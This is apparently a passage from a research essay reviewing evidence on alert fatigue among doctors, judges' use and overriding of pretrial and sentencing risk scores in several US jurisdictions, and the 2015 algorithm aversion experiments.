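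Other results on repetition conflict. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* (2022), a review of 60 articles, lists one study in which the odds of acceptance were 30% higher for repeated alerts and another in which they were 97% lower. The 97% figure is for repeats with the same drug and the same patient, so the doctor may have already decided these cases.

Nurse practitioners in New York were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology. If so, they learn more from an alert and have better reason to read it.

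The best evidence that bad alerts make people respond less to good ones comes from UCLA's clinics, where a notice appeared whenever a patient's questionnaire suggested depression. *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) followed 418 physicians through 55,649 visits with this notice. For well over a year, the share of notices they responded to stayed between 50% and 60%, though habituation would predict a decline. Then, in June 2019, the average number of other alerts in these visits doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, and the response rate for the depression notice gradually fell.

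Physicians who had seen fewer than 125 alerts of any kind in the previous 90 days responded 39% of the time, compared with 20% for those who had seen more than 720, after adjusting for differences among doctors and among patients. Comparing the same physicians at different times gave much the same result. Other alerts in the same visit made less difference. Physicians responded 35% of the time when there were none and 30% when there were three or more.

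The notice had not become less useful, so distrust of that notice cannot explain the drop. Doctors may have come to distrust alerts in general, or months of alerts may have tired them. However, Murad and colleagues counted only clicks within the notice, so a doctor who closed it and treated the depression anyway counted as not responding.

Laboratory researchers have studied this spillover as the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make people slower or less likely to respond to later alarms. Ancker and colleagues describe it as well established for audible and visual alarms. One proposed mechanism is probability matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as they turn out to be real. If 20% are real, people respond to about 20%. This is a poor strategy when people can't tell true alarms from false ones, because they miss about 80% of the true ones. Under the threshold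 rule, they would respond to all of the alarms or to none.

A randomized trial by Baseman and colleagues also found evidence of overload. Health workers received public health messages by email, fax or text, and for each extra message a week, the odds that they could recall a message's content fell by 41%. But the trial tested only memory, and reviews of override rates have found no consistent link between the number of alerts and the share that doctors override.

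People can also distrust alerts without being fatigued by them. A hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that because the alerts were ineffective, staff did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved".

On balance, reasonable distrust explains most dismissals of bad alerts, but it does not explain why doctors also dismiss good ones. The total number of alerts seems to matter for those. Of the three explanations, simple habituation has the weakest evidence.

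### What happens when alerts become more precise

If distrust is the main problem, doctors should accept more alerts once hospitals remove the false ones. Several hospitals have tried.

At University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, the hospital with the 14-day rule, the patient was still on both drugs in only 1.1% of the overridden alerts for the most common pair of anticoagulants. *Impact of Tailored Screening Intervals on the Burden of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Van De Sijpe, Walgraeve and colleagues, 2024) describes how the hospital replaced the rule for 27 common alerts with separate time windows, based on how long each drug acts and which one came first. A doctor who starts a factor Xa inhibitor (a newer type of anticoagulant) now sees the alert only if the patient had warfarin within the past four days or low-molecular-weight heparin within the past 12 hours.

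The software issued 23,429 alerts on 50 randomly chosen days before the change and 17,619 on 50 after it. Relative to the number of prescriptions, alerts fell by 36%, or about 201 a day. Alerts for very severe interactions fell from 3,181 to 1,140. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024), the journal version, reports that the software still caught the true interactions. Neither version gives acceptance rates. Even if every removed alert was false, a 36% cut would raise the PPV by only about half, so a doctor who had to read 50 alerts to find a real problem would now read 32.

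Filters that use patient data can remove many more alerts. Muylle and colleagues' potassium filter, which took account of recent blood tests, raised acceptance of alerts from 5.7% to 86.5%, according to *Evaluation of context-specific alerts for potassium-increasing drug-drug interactions* (2019). Some of that rise comes from a change in what counted as acceptance. The old alerts told doctors never to combine the drugs, so only dropping the combination counted. Many of the new ones asked doctors to monitor potassium, and doing so counted too. The table instead uses the share of patients who received both drugs, and the gap on that measure is smaller but still large.

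Machine-learning systems learn from past prescriptions which orders look unusual, and they raise far fewer alerts. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes MedAware, a system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel that raised close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (2024) reports acceptance figures for what appears to be the same comparison and describes another hospital that combined rules with machine learning.

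| Change | Alerts before | Alerts after | Acceptance before | Acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored time windows (Leuven) | 9.8 per 100 prescriptions | 6.3 per 100 prescriptions | – | – |
| Intermediate-severity alerts removed | 19,217 | 4,461 | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Potassium results used | 1,461 | 89 | 24.4% | 87.6% |
| Rules replaced by machine learning (Sheba) | about 100 for each later alert | 1 | 5.3% | 43% |
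| Rules combined with machine learning | 1,613 a month | 158 a month | – | – |

The row on intermediate-severity alerts comes from a study by Knight and colleagues, listed in *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*. The hospital removed more than three quarters of its alerts, but doctors overrode 96% of the rest. Severity labels are so inconsistent that filtering by them does not raise the PPV much.

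The same review lists a later project by Muylle and colleagues that separates precision from volume. They changed the display, the severity levels and the time windows, and added patient data. Alerts rose from 1,087 in eight months to 2,630 in the next eight, yet prescribers were four times as likely to accept one. That is hard to explain by overload. (The improvement was much smaller, at 16%, when the researchers counted whether patients actually received the drugs.)

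Rare alerts can also fail to convince doctors. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested MedGuard at a hospital in Taiwan. MedGuard is a machine-learning program that flags drugs with no matching diagnosis, and some of the researchers worked for its developer. It raised alerts on only 2.28% of prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of these alerts. Eye specialists accepted 97%, while rheumatologists, who saw the fewest alerts relative to their prescriptions, accepted none.

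Acceptance of the alerts also fell over the year, from 72% to 51%, before levelling off. Doctors may have become habituated to them, but the number of doctors using the program also grew from 17 to 44 over the same period, and the newcomers may have been harder to convince. Accepting an alert often meant only adding a missing diagnosis to the record, so the acceptance rates are a poor measure of how much harm the alerts prevented.

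In the most rigorous test of precise alerts, Beeler and colleagues randomly assigned 29 clinical units in Zurich to show or hide notices about pairs of drugs that raise potassium for a year. A notice appeared only if the patient's potassium was already high, or if nobody had measured it recently or planned to. The notices did not reduce long gaps between potassium tests or episodes of high potassium. In the units with notices, 4.66% of the gaps exceeded 72 hours, against 4.06% in the units without.

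Alert fatigue is an unlikely reason, because the hospital had no other automatic interaction alerts. Doctors who saw no reminders acted much like those who did. In situations that would have triggered a reminder, they tested potassium in 49% of cases and stopped the combination in 48%, compared with 52% and 45% in the units with reminders. The reminders were accurate but of little use, because they mostly prompted doctors to do what they were about to do anyway.

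### The true alerts that filters remove

A stricter filter nearly always hides some true alerts along with the false ones. Suppose the hospital with 10,000 prescriptions adopts a filter that cuts false alerts from 998 to 48 but also reduces the number of dangerous prescriptions caught from 19 to 14, out of 20. The PPV rises from 1.9% to 23%. But because there are fewer true alerts to act on, patients are safer only if doctors become at least 36% more likely to act on each one. If doctors used to act on 30% of true alerts, they now have to act on more than about 41%.

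By this standard, some of the successes look less impressive. In Knight and colleagues' study, the share of alerts that doctors accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9% after the change, but the number they accepted fell from about 400 (of 19,217) to about 170 (of 4,461). If the two periods were equally long, doctors followed fewer than half as many warnings as before. Whether that harmed anyone depends on how many of the lost warnings mattered.

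The Sheba figures have the same problem. *Partnerships to advance patient safety* credits the new system with over eight times as many prescribing changes, but this is almost certainly a per-alert comparison, since 43% of the new system's alerts led to changes, about eight times the 5.3% under the old rules. For every 1,000 alerts under the old rules, doctors made 53 changes. The new system would raise about ten alerts in their place, leading to about four changes. It does find some errors that rules miss, since 68% of its alerts in a Boston study would not have come from the existing software. Replacing the rules entirely would still lose most of the changes they prompted.

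Some developers do report how many errors their systems miss. In the system that cut alerts from 1,613 to 158 a month, 73% of alerts were correct, but the system missed 19% of errors. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* also covers a program that looks for atypical orders and missed 74% of them.

Claims that a filter is safe are often based on too few cases. Muylle and colleagues found no significant change in the odds of high potassium after introducing their filter, but the confidence interval ran from an 83% fall to a nearly sevenfold rise. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured patient outcomes.

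### When dismissing alerts becomes a habit

The threshold rule can justify ignoring a type of alert that is nearly always wrong, but not closing every alert unread. Glancing at the drug names takes a second or two and lets a doctor dismiss a familiar false alarm but stop at an unusual alert. A doctor who closes alerts without looking saves almost no time and misses the rare true one.

Some doctors seem to close alerts without reading them. Elias and colleagues found that clinicians closed 26% of inpatient alerts in under two seconds, which the researchers took as a likely sign of habit. The median time spent on a new pop-up about high blood pressure fell from ten seconds to six within three months. But doctors can also read a familiar alert faster, so timing alone doesn't show that they had stopped reading.

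Two studies that Ancker and colleagues summarise give more direct evidence that clinicians dismiss alerts out of habit. In a simulation by van der Sijs and colleagues, clinicians under time pressure mishandled some alerts by acting without conscious thought. The summary gives the number as both 8 of 211 and 13%, which cannot both be right. When Miller and colleagues had experts review overrides of warfarin interaction alerts, the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time, which suggests that clinicians were not reading each alert carefully.

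Nurses face the same problem with monitors worn by patients. According to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alarms that could have signalled real deterioration, and in some cases to switch alarms off.

The rule also works only if the person reading the alert weighs the harm properly. Every alert interrupts the doctor, but most of the harm from a missed warning falls on the patient. A doctor can easily set the threshold too high without noticing, because most of the alerts she ignores are false and nothing happens. If she closes alerts unread, she also can't tell when they have improved.

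## What judges do with risk scores

Judges often reject algorithms' recommendations to release people, and their reasons have less to do with the quality of the predictions than with what they want and fear. Alert fatigue can't explain why judges depart from algorithms, because a judge sees one score per defendant, not a stream of mostly false warnings, and has to make a decision about that defendant anyway.

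### How a score becomes a recommendation

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. Judges often set money bail, which keeps the defendant in jail unless he can put up a sum of money. Bail is meant to ensure that he returns to court and to keep the public safe.

Many of the risk assessments used at bail hearings are checklists that a clerk could fill in by hand. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 counties use. It adds up points for nine factors, including the defendant's age, criminal record and missed hearings. Its designers got the weights from a statistical analysis of 750,000 cases.

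Kentucky used its own checklist from March 2011 to the middle of 2013. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, gives the points in full:

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Charged with a new offence while another case is pending | 7 |
| Past conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address, or less than a year in the area | 2 |
| Wanted for missing court, or missed it before in a felony or misdemeanor case | 2 |
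| Past misdemeanor conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Missed court before over a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Past felony conviction | 1 |
| Past conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 points was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A man with no verified income, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed hearing would have 5 points, which was low risk. Another pending case would raise his total to 12, which was moderate risk, and a history of drug abuse would then raise it to 14, which was high risk. The judge heard only the level, so a defendant with 6 points and one with 13 were both reported as moderate risk.

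To turn risk scores into recommendations, someone has to write a second table that matches each risk level to an action, such as release without money bail. This table is a policy choice, because the same scores can be matched to very different recommendations. In 2011, Kentucky's legislature recommended no money bail for all low- and moderate-risk cases, which made up 90% of the total. Judges had previously chosen no money bail in only 32% of cases. According to Albright, to keep that rate, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14.

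A judge who overrides a recommendation may still agree with the prediction behind it. For example, she may accept that a defendant has a 15% chance of missing court but think that risk is too high to release him.

Judges in Kentucky could easily override the recommendation. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer employed by the court phoned the judge, described the case and gave the risk level. The judge decided within minutes. She had to give a reason for rejecting the recommendation, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

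### What happened in Kentucky

Kentucky passed House Bill 463 to relieve jails and prisons that had filled up between 2000 and 2010. Before the law took effect on June 8, 2011, pretrial officers could choose whether to mention a defendant's risk level to the judge. The law made the risk level a required part of the conversation and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk.

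The law professor Megan Stevenson measured the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had followed the recommendations, the share of defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to a policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018). It rose by 4 points.

Judges changed the terms of release more than this suggests. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. That is more than the 4-point rise in releases, most likely because many of these people would have found the money for bail and been released anyway.

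Even that change faded, and more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept.

The drift thesis predicts that judges will defer to the advice more over time, but Kentucky's judges moved away from it over almost five years. Conditions were close to ideal for a habit of approving everything, since the judges heard the same kind of advice by phone day after day, under time pressure, and could accept it without giving a reason. The comparison is imperfect because the checklist in the table went out of use in 2013, and judges were responding to a different score by the end. Still, it's hard to see how that change could hide a growing habit of deference.

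Blomberg, Casey and Pesta (2022), in *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice*, report similarly disappointing results from a large county in the southeastern United States that adopted a risk assessment. They found little sign of shorter detention or more release without money bail, and attributed this largely to judges departing from the recommendations.

### Changing the recommendation but not the score

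Albright used the same Kentucky law to show that the recommendations had a large effect, at least in the first two years, so the Kentucky evidence doesn't establish that judges ignore algorithms.

Algorithms' predictions and recommendations are usually introduced together, so nobody can tell which of the two changed people's decisions. In Kentucky, the risk levels were already in use when the recommendations were introduced, and officers calculated the score the same way from March 2011 to June 2013. Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from that period. She left out offences for which the same law told police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because that change would have altered the mix of cases.

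She first compares risk groups. Judges had set no money bail in about 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases before the law, and the recommendations raised this by 15 percentage points, or about half. The rate did not rise similarly in high-risk cases, which had no recommendation.

For her second comparison, Albright used defendants with almost identical scores. Someone with 13 points was at moderate risk and got the lenient recommendation, while someone with 14 was at high risk and did not. But the judge also heard a different label for each, and people just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the gap between the two groups before the law from the gap after it. She then did the same at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not.

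| Scores compared | Extra leniency for the lower score, before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 14 points | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| 5 and 6 points | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Some judges may not have heard the risk level until the law made it compulsory, in which case part of the 6.2 percentage points could come from the label rather than the recommendation. The second row adjusts for this. At the lower line, the label made a difference of 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after. The first figure is 80% of the second, so Albright infers that judges were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Since 16% of defendants who scored 14 avoided money bail, this is a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

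The period before the law lasted less than three months, so the estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise. But a simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only misdemeanor charges and had no risk points. Any judge could see that they were low-risk without being told, yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66%.

Stevenson's and Albright's results are more compatible than they seem. If 31% of the people covered by the recommendation got lenient bail before the law, and the recommendation added 15 percentage points, then about 46% got it afterwards. That is a big change, but it means judges still overrode the recommendation more than half the time. Albright's data also end in 2013, too early to show that most of the gain had disappeared by 2016.

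### A recommendation as cover

Albright argues that a recommendation can change a judge's decision even if it contains no new information, because it changes the consequences the judge faces for a mistake.

If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If she keeps someone in jail who would have behaved perfectly well, nobody will ever know, because he never had the chance to show it. In Albright's model, a judge therefore sets money bail when

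*P*(misconduct) × *C*(misconduct) > *P*(detention) × *C*(detention)

The left side is the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or be rearrested, multiplied by how bad that would be for the judge. The right side is the chance that money bail will keep him in jail, multiplied by how bad having jailed him would be for the judge.

Suppose that a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and that the judge would then receive 10 units of blame. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, a harm she weighs at 3 units. The expected blame from releasing him (0.2 × 10 = 2) is greater than the expected harm from money bail (0.5 × 3 = 1.5), so she sets money bail. If the legislature recommends release, she can point to that recommendation if he misbehaves, and her share of the blame falls to 7 units. Her expected blame is then 1.4, so she releases him,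 although her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

Albright's data rule out the idea that recommendations work only by telling judges about risk, but they don't directly show that blame is the reason. The bail data would look much the same if judges had followed the legislature because they thought they should respect its wishes. Her direct evidence on blame is anecdotal. One example is a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Those calls came partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

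Virginia offers some indirect evidence that low risk scores can protect lenient judges from criticism. In the early 2000s, its courts began using risk scores in sentencing, including for sex offences. For these offences, the score could only make the guidelines harsher, by raising the top of the recommended range for people at high risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that sentences for sex offenders nevertheless fell overall, rising for people with high scores but falling by more for people with low ones. Many of the judges interviewed for the study said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have given them a second opinion to cite if they were attacked for leniency. The scores could also have convinced judges that sex offenders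 were less dangerous than they had thought, but this is less likely because the scores only ranked offenders and gave no reoffending rates.

If Albright is right, judges can follow an algorithm without trusting it, as long as they believe that the public, or the voters at the next election, will accept it as an excuse. This differs from how the drift thesis says algorithms influence judges. It might also explain why the effect faded in Kentucky, since an algorithm would give judges the most cover while a reform is new and the legislature visibly supports it. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

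### Virginia's judges and the young

Virginia also used risk scores for nonviolent felonies, to divert low-risk offenders from jail or prison to other punishments. Scoring just low enough to be recommended for diversion, rather than just too high, reduced an offender's chance of going to jail or prison by 6 percentage points and shortened sentences by about 23%. But judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders the guidelines recommended for diversion.

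Judges in Virginia regularly treated young defendants leniently despite their high risk scores. Young defendants scored high because age is one of the best predictors of crime, and Stevenson and Doleac note that almost every risk assessment gives it a lot of weight.

The researchers simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the recommendations. The table shows how much worse young defendants would have fared relative to older ones, compared with when judges had no risk scores.

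| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | As judges used the scores | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | 4 points higher | 15 points higher |
| Sentence length | 12% longer | 53% longer |

So judges prevented roughly three quarters of the extra punishment that the scores would have brought the young.

These overrides look like mistakes only if the purpose of a sentence is to lock up the people most likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. A judge can believe that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 45-year-old and still give him the shorter sentence, because she bases it partly on what he deserves, which the risk score doesn't measure.

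The pattern alone can't prove that this is what judges were thinking, since they might instead have underestimated how often young people reoffend. But the legal tradition is so old and widely known that a difference in goals seems the better explanation. Researchers had predicted large gains from algorithms by assuming that judges who release high-risk people have misjudged the risk. But where judges knew the risk and had other reasons to release someone, a better prediction will not change their minds.

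Risk scores achieved little of what Virginia had hoped. Overall, nonviolent offenders were as likely to go to jail or prison as before, because judges had in effect moved prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, which suggests that they did not find them useful. In Kentucky, too, deference to a risk score had declined with experience.

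If judges had always followed the recommendations, the results would not have been clearly better. In the journal version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for young defendants. Whether the judges' discretion did more good than harm depends on how one weighs those two effects, and one cannot decide that by measuring predictive accuracy.

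The argument that judges are pursuing different goals is weaker for bail than for sentencing. A sentence is supposed to reflect what the offender deserves, but bail applies to people who haven't been convicted, and its purpose is to secure their return to court and protect the public. A judge who sets high bail because the alleged crime is disgusting is pursuing a goal that bail law doesn't recognise. Stevenson and Doleac still expect reluctance to jail teenagers to affect bail decisions too.

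### How far judges differ, and in which direction

Statewide averages hide differences between judges. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* reports that judges vary greatly in how they use risk assessment in sentencing, and that judges surveyed were quite divided in their attitudes to it.

In bail decisions, a defendant's chance of release can depend a good deal on which judge hears the case, because judges differ in how often they follow risk assessments. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that when the assessment recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. The area judges represented, their age and their previous occupation all helped to predict how often they would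 follow the advice, but half of the variation was unrelated to any characteristic the researchers could observe.

The judges who followed the recommendations most often released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them least. Yet the defendants who came before the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the stricter judges could release more people without making the public less safe. This conclusion holds if the two groups of judges had similar defendants. If the stricter judges worked in areas with more dangerous defendants, similar reoffending rates could mean that their strictness prevented some crime.

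New York City has the most detailed figures showing which recommendations judges reject. Its assessment estimates how likely people are to come back to court, and usually recommends release on recognizance (a promise to return, with no bail or supervision). The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments (first court appearances) from 2021 to 2023.

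| Charge | Release recommended | Release granted | Release recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 78% | 83% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% |
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% |

When judges departed from the recommendations, they were nearly always harsher. In violent felony cases, the assessment recommended release 79% of the time, and judges followed 30% of those recommendations. These made up about 24 of the 25 releases in every 100 cases, so judges hardly ever released anyone the assessment had not recommended for release. In 41% of the cases with a release recommendation, they set bail or sent the defendant straight to jail.

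Release rates also varied by borough. Among people charged with a nonviolent felony and recommended for release, those in the Bronx were 1.8 times as likely to be released as those in Manhattan or Staten Island.

The assessment's recommendations were about the same for violent and nonviolent felonies, but the judges treated the two very differently. Risk checklists tend to give the current charge little weight because it predicts future behaviour less well than one might think. On Kentucky's list, a charge for one of the three most serious classes of felony added only one point out of 24, whereas judges give the charge far more weight. Anwar and colleagues also found that judges often depart from recommendations because they penalise the seriousness of the charge and the defendant's record more heavily than the assessment does.

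Some of this is defensible. Defendants facing a serious charge may be no more likely to cause trouble, but the trouble they cause can be much worse. New York's assessment estimates only whether people will return to court, so a judge worried about violence is considering a risk it doesn't measure.

New York's judges in effect counted criminal records and unstable housing twice, which is harder to defend. The assessment had already taken points off for past warrants, past convictions and unstable housing before it recommended release, but judges were still less likely to follow the recommendation when one of these was present.

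Judges in Chicago can depart far from release even though the law tells them to start from it. Illinois abolished money bail in September 2023. A prosecutor who wants someone jailed before trial must now file a petition and prove by clear and convincing evidence that there is very strong evidence that the defendant committed the offence, that he is dangerous or likely to flee, and that no conditions of release would be enough. Judges are also supposed to consider his score on the Public Safety Assessment.

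In May and June 2025, more than 50 volunteers observed 167 pretrial hearings at Chicago's main criminal courthouse. Segal, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *Changing Landscapes* that 30.5% of defendants had low risk scores, and that judges jailed 80.4% of this group or put them on electronic monitoring. That is about 41 of the 51 low-scoring defendants. Judges ordered jail in 73.8% of all the hearings, according to WTTW News' *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk* (2026).

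Those figures are less damning than they look. The volunteers saw only cases in which a prosecutor had already asked for detention, which left out the low-risk defendants whom nobody wanted to jail. The 80.4% also includes both people who went home with an ankle monitor and people who went to jail. The Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice, which ran the project, had campaigned for the law and has a view about how judges should apply it.

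About two thirds of the cases were for possessing a gun, and the county's chief prosecutor requires her staff to seek detention for certain gun charges. So in many hearings, a prosecutor asked the judge to jail someone with a low risk score. The chief judge's office told WTTW News that the law sets no quota for releases and that judges were using the discretion it gives them.

The volunteers' impressions had also changed since the law was new. In late 2023, court-watchers for the same organisation described judges who asked questions and weighed each person's circumstances and score. By 2025, Segal and colleagues had the impression that judges were not taking the scores into account. Impressions from two groups of volunteers are weak evidence of a trend, but they are consistent with the scores' fading influence in Kentucky and Virginia.

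### Citing a score when it helps

Judges also cite scores in court, which can make an algorithm look more influential than it is. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large courts about how they use scores in pretrial decisions. The judges cited scores selectively, to make punitive decisions look legitimate. A high score helps them do this because people generally regard risk assessments as objective. But a score can also misrepresent a defendant's risk, and a judge who relies on an inaccurate score puts her authority in doubt.

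Suppose that a judge has already decided to jail 40 of 100 defendants. In explaining her decisions, she cites the risk score for the 25 who have high scores and the seriousness of the charge for the other 15. She would have jailed the same 40 people without the algorithm, but anyone reading the transcripts would see it cited in most of her detention orders and might well conclude that it had influenced them. The 95% acceptance rate among Spain's police is ambiguous for the same reason.

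Interviews can reveal this habit but can't show how common it is. Judges may not know their own reasons, and some may prefer to tell a researcher that they, not the algorithm, are in charge.

The judges Esthappan studied and those Albright studied both used algorithms to protect themselves from criticism, but with opposite results, perhaps because they had different things to cite. Kentucky's law recommended leniency for low and moderate risk and made no recommendation for high risk, so a judge could cite it to justify releasing someone but not jailing him. Where a court gives judges only a score, they can cite it for either decision. Since the public mostly punishes mistaken releases, judges probably have more use for a score that supports jail.

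### Who gains and loses when judges depart

In New York City, the assessment recommended release for 78% of Black and Hispanic defendants charged with a violent felony and 77% of white ones. Among defendants recommended for release, judges followed the recommendation for 26% of those who were Black, 32% of those who were Hispanic and 43% of those who were white. So about 20 of every 100 Black people charged with a violent felony were recommended for release and got it, compared with about 33 of every 100 white people.

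The Data Collaborative for Justice linked the gap to the factors that judges count twice. If Black defendants are more likely to have a past conviction or warrant, a judge who gives too much weight to criminal records will treat them more harshly even if she ignores race.

In slides on her Kentucky study, Albright reports that judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Anwar and colleagues found that racial gaps in detention shrank as judges followed the recommendations more.

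Obeying an algorithm doesn't necessarily narrow racial gaps. In Virginia, Black defendants had substantially higher risk scores than others, although race was not part of the calculation. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial gaps in sentencing across the state, but the gap did grow in the courts where judges responded to the scores most. It grew partly because of the scores themselves and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score. In simulations, full compliance might have widened the gap slightly, though that result was not robust.

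The results differ mainly because the recommendations differ. New York's recommendations were nearly equal across racial groups, so almost all of the inequality arose where judges departed from them, and it would have been smaller if judges had followed them more often. Virginia's scores were already unequal, so a judge who followed them exactly would have passed that inequality on.

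## Algorithm aversion: what happens after people see an algorithm err

When doctors or judges override an algorithm, they may have information it lacks, or want something other than an accurate prediction. Laboratory experiments can remove both complications by giving the person and the algorithm the same information and paying people only for accuracy. The researchers also know the right answers, so they can tell when people under-use the better forecast. The best-known experiments of this kind introduced the term "algorithm aversion". It means rejecting an algorithm in favour of a human judgment that is no better, because the adviser is an algorithm or because people have seen it err.

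### The 2015 experiments

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with almost 2,400 people in total. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read real past students' application details, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how well each student had done, as a percentile of the class. The researchers told them that the admissions office had a statistical model that made the same prediction from the same data.

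Participants first went through a practice stage, for which the researchers randomly divided them into four groups:

- One group made 15 forecasts and learned the right answer after each.
- One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the right answer after each.
- One group did both, and so could compare its own errors with the model's.
- One group skipped this stage.

Everyone then had ten more students to predict, with a $1 bonus for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine the bonus for all ten students.

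The model was the better bet in every group. On average it would have earned people $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet people who had watched the model perform were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing their own errors did not make people significantly less willing to bet on themselves.

The later experiments changed one or two things at a time. One put all 206 participants in the group that saw both sets of forecasts and varied how the bonus worked. Two others, numbered 3a and 3b, asked people to rank US states by number of departing airline passengers. In the last experiment, people chose between the model and the forecasts of an earlier participant. The published test statistics give a rough estimate of how much smaller the share betting on the model was among people who had seen both sets of forecasts than among people who had not seen the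 model perform.

| Experiment | Task | Alternative to the model | Fall among all who watched both | Fall among those who saw the model win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Business students | Own forecasts | about 40 points | about 33 points |
| 3a | Airline passengers | Own forecasts | about 13 points | about 10 points |
| 3b | Airline passengers | Own forecasts | about 15 points | about 12 points |
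| 4 | Business students | Another participant's forecasts | about 24 points | about 17 points |

The surprising results are in the right-hand column. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who watched both forecasters saw the model do better, yet even they were less likely to bet on it than people who knew nothing about its record. This difference was not statistically significant in experiment 3a, which had 410 participants. Dietvorst and colleagues ran a direct replication, experiment 3b, with 1,036 people because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and the effect was clear in that larger sample.

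People may have abandoned the business-school model so readily because it was not very good. If percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, always guessing 50 misses by 25 on average. The model was barely better, missing by 22 or 23, while the participants missed by 27 to 29. In the first experiment, about a third of those who saw both the model's forecasts and their own did at least as well as the model. In the airline task, the model missed by only four or five places out of 50, about half the participants' error, and support for it fell much less. The airline participants were also online workers rather than people in a laboratory, so the model's quality may not fully explain the difference.

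### Why a machine's errors might count for more

Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, drivers may stop trusting a satnav that picks a slow route, even though they forgive themselves for the same mistake.

Seeing the business-school model perform also lowered people's confidence in it. In the first experiment, people who had not seen it perform rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and people who had seen it rated it at about 2.6. Both groups rated their confidence in their own forecasts between 2.5 and 2.7, whether or not they had seen their own errors. People who had seen the model therefore trusted it about as much as themselves, and most of them chose their own forecasts over the model's. Across all five experiments, most people chose the model only if they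 trusted it more than the human forecaster. If they trusted both equally, they usually chose the human.

Some of the lost confidence in the model was reasonable. In experiment 3b, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it could place only 6, so anyone who watched it was bound to think less of it. But people also overestimated themselves, expecting to get 17 states exactly right when they could get only 2. Those who saw both the model's forecasts and their own had the evidence to correct both beliefs. Afterwards, they still expected the model to get nearly twice as many states exactly right as they themselves would.

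This also counts against an older explanation, that people choose the human because they think only a human might get the answer exactly right. In every group, people thought the model was more likely than a human to make a perfect forecast. Even among participants in experiment 3b who thought the model more likely to be perfect, 55% of those who had watched it bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

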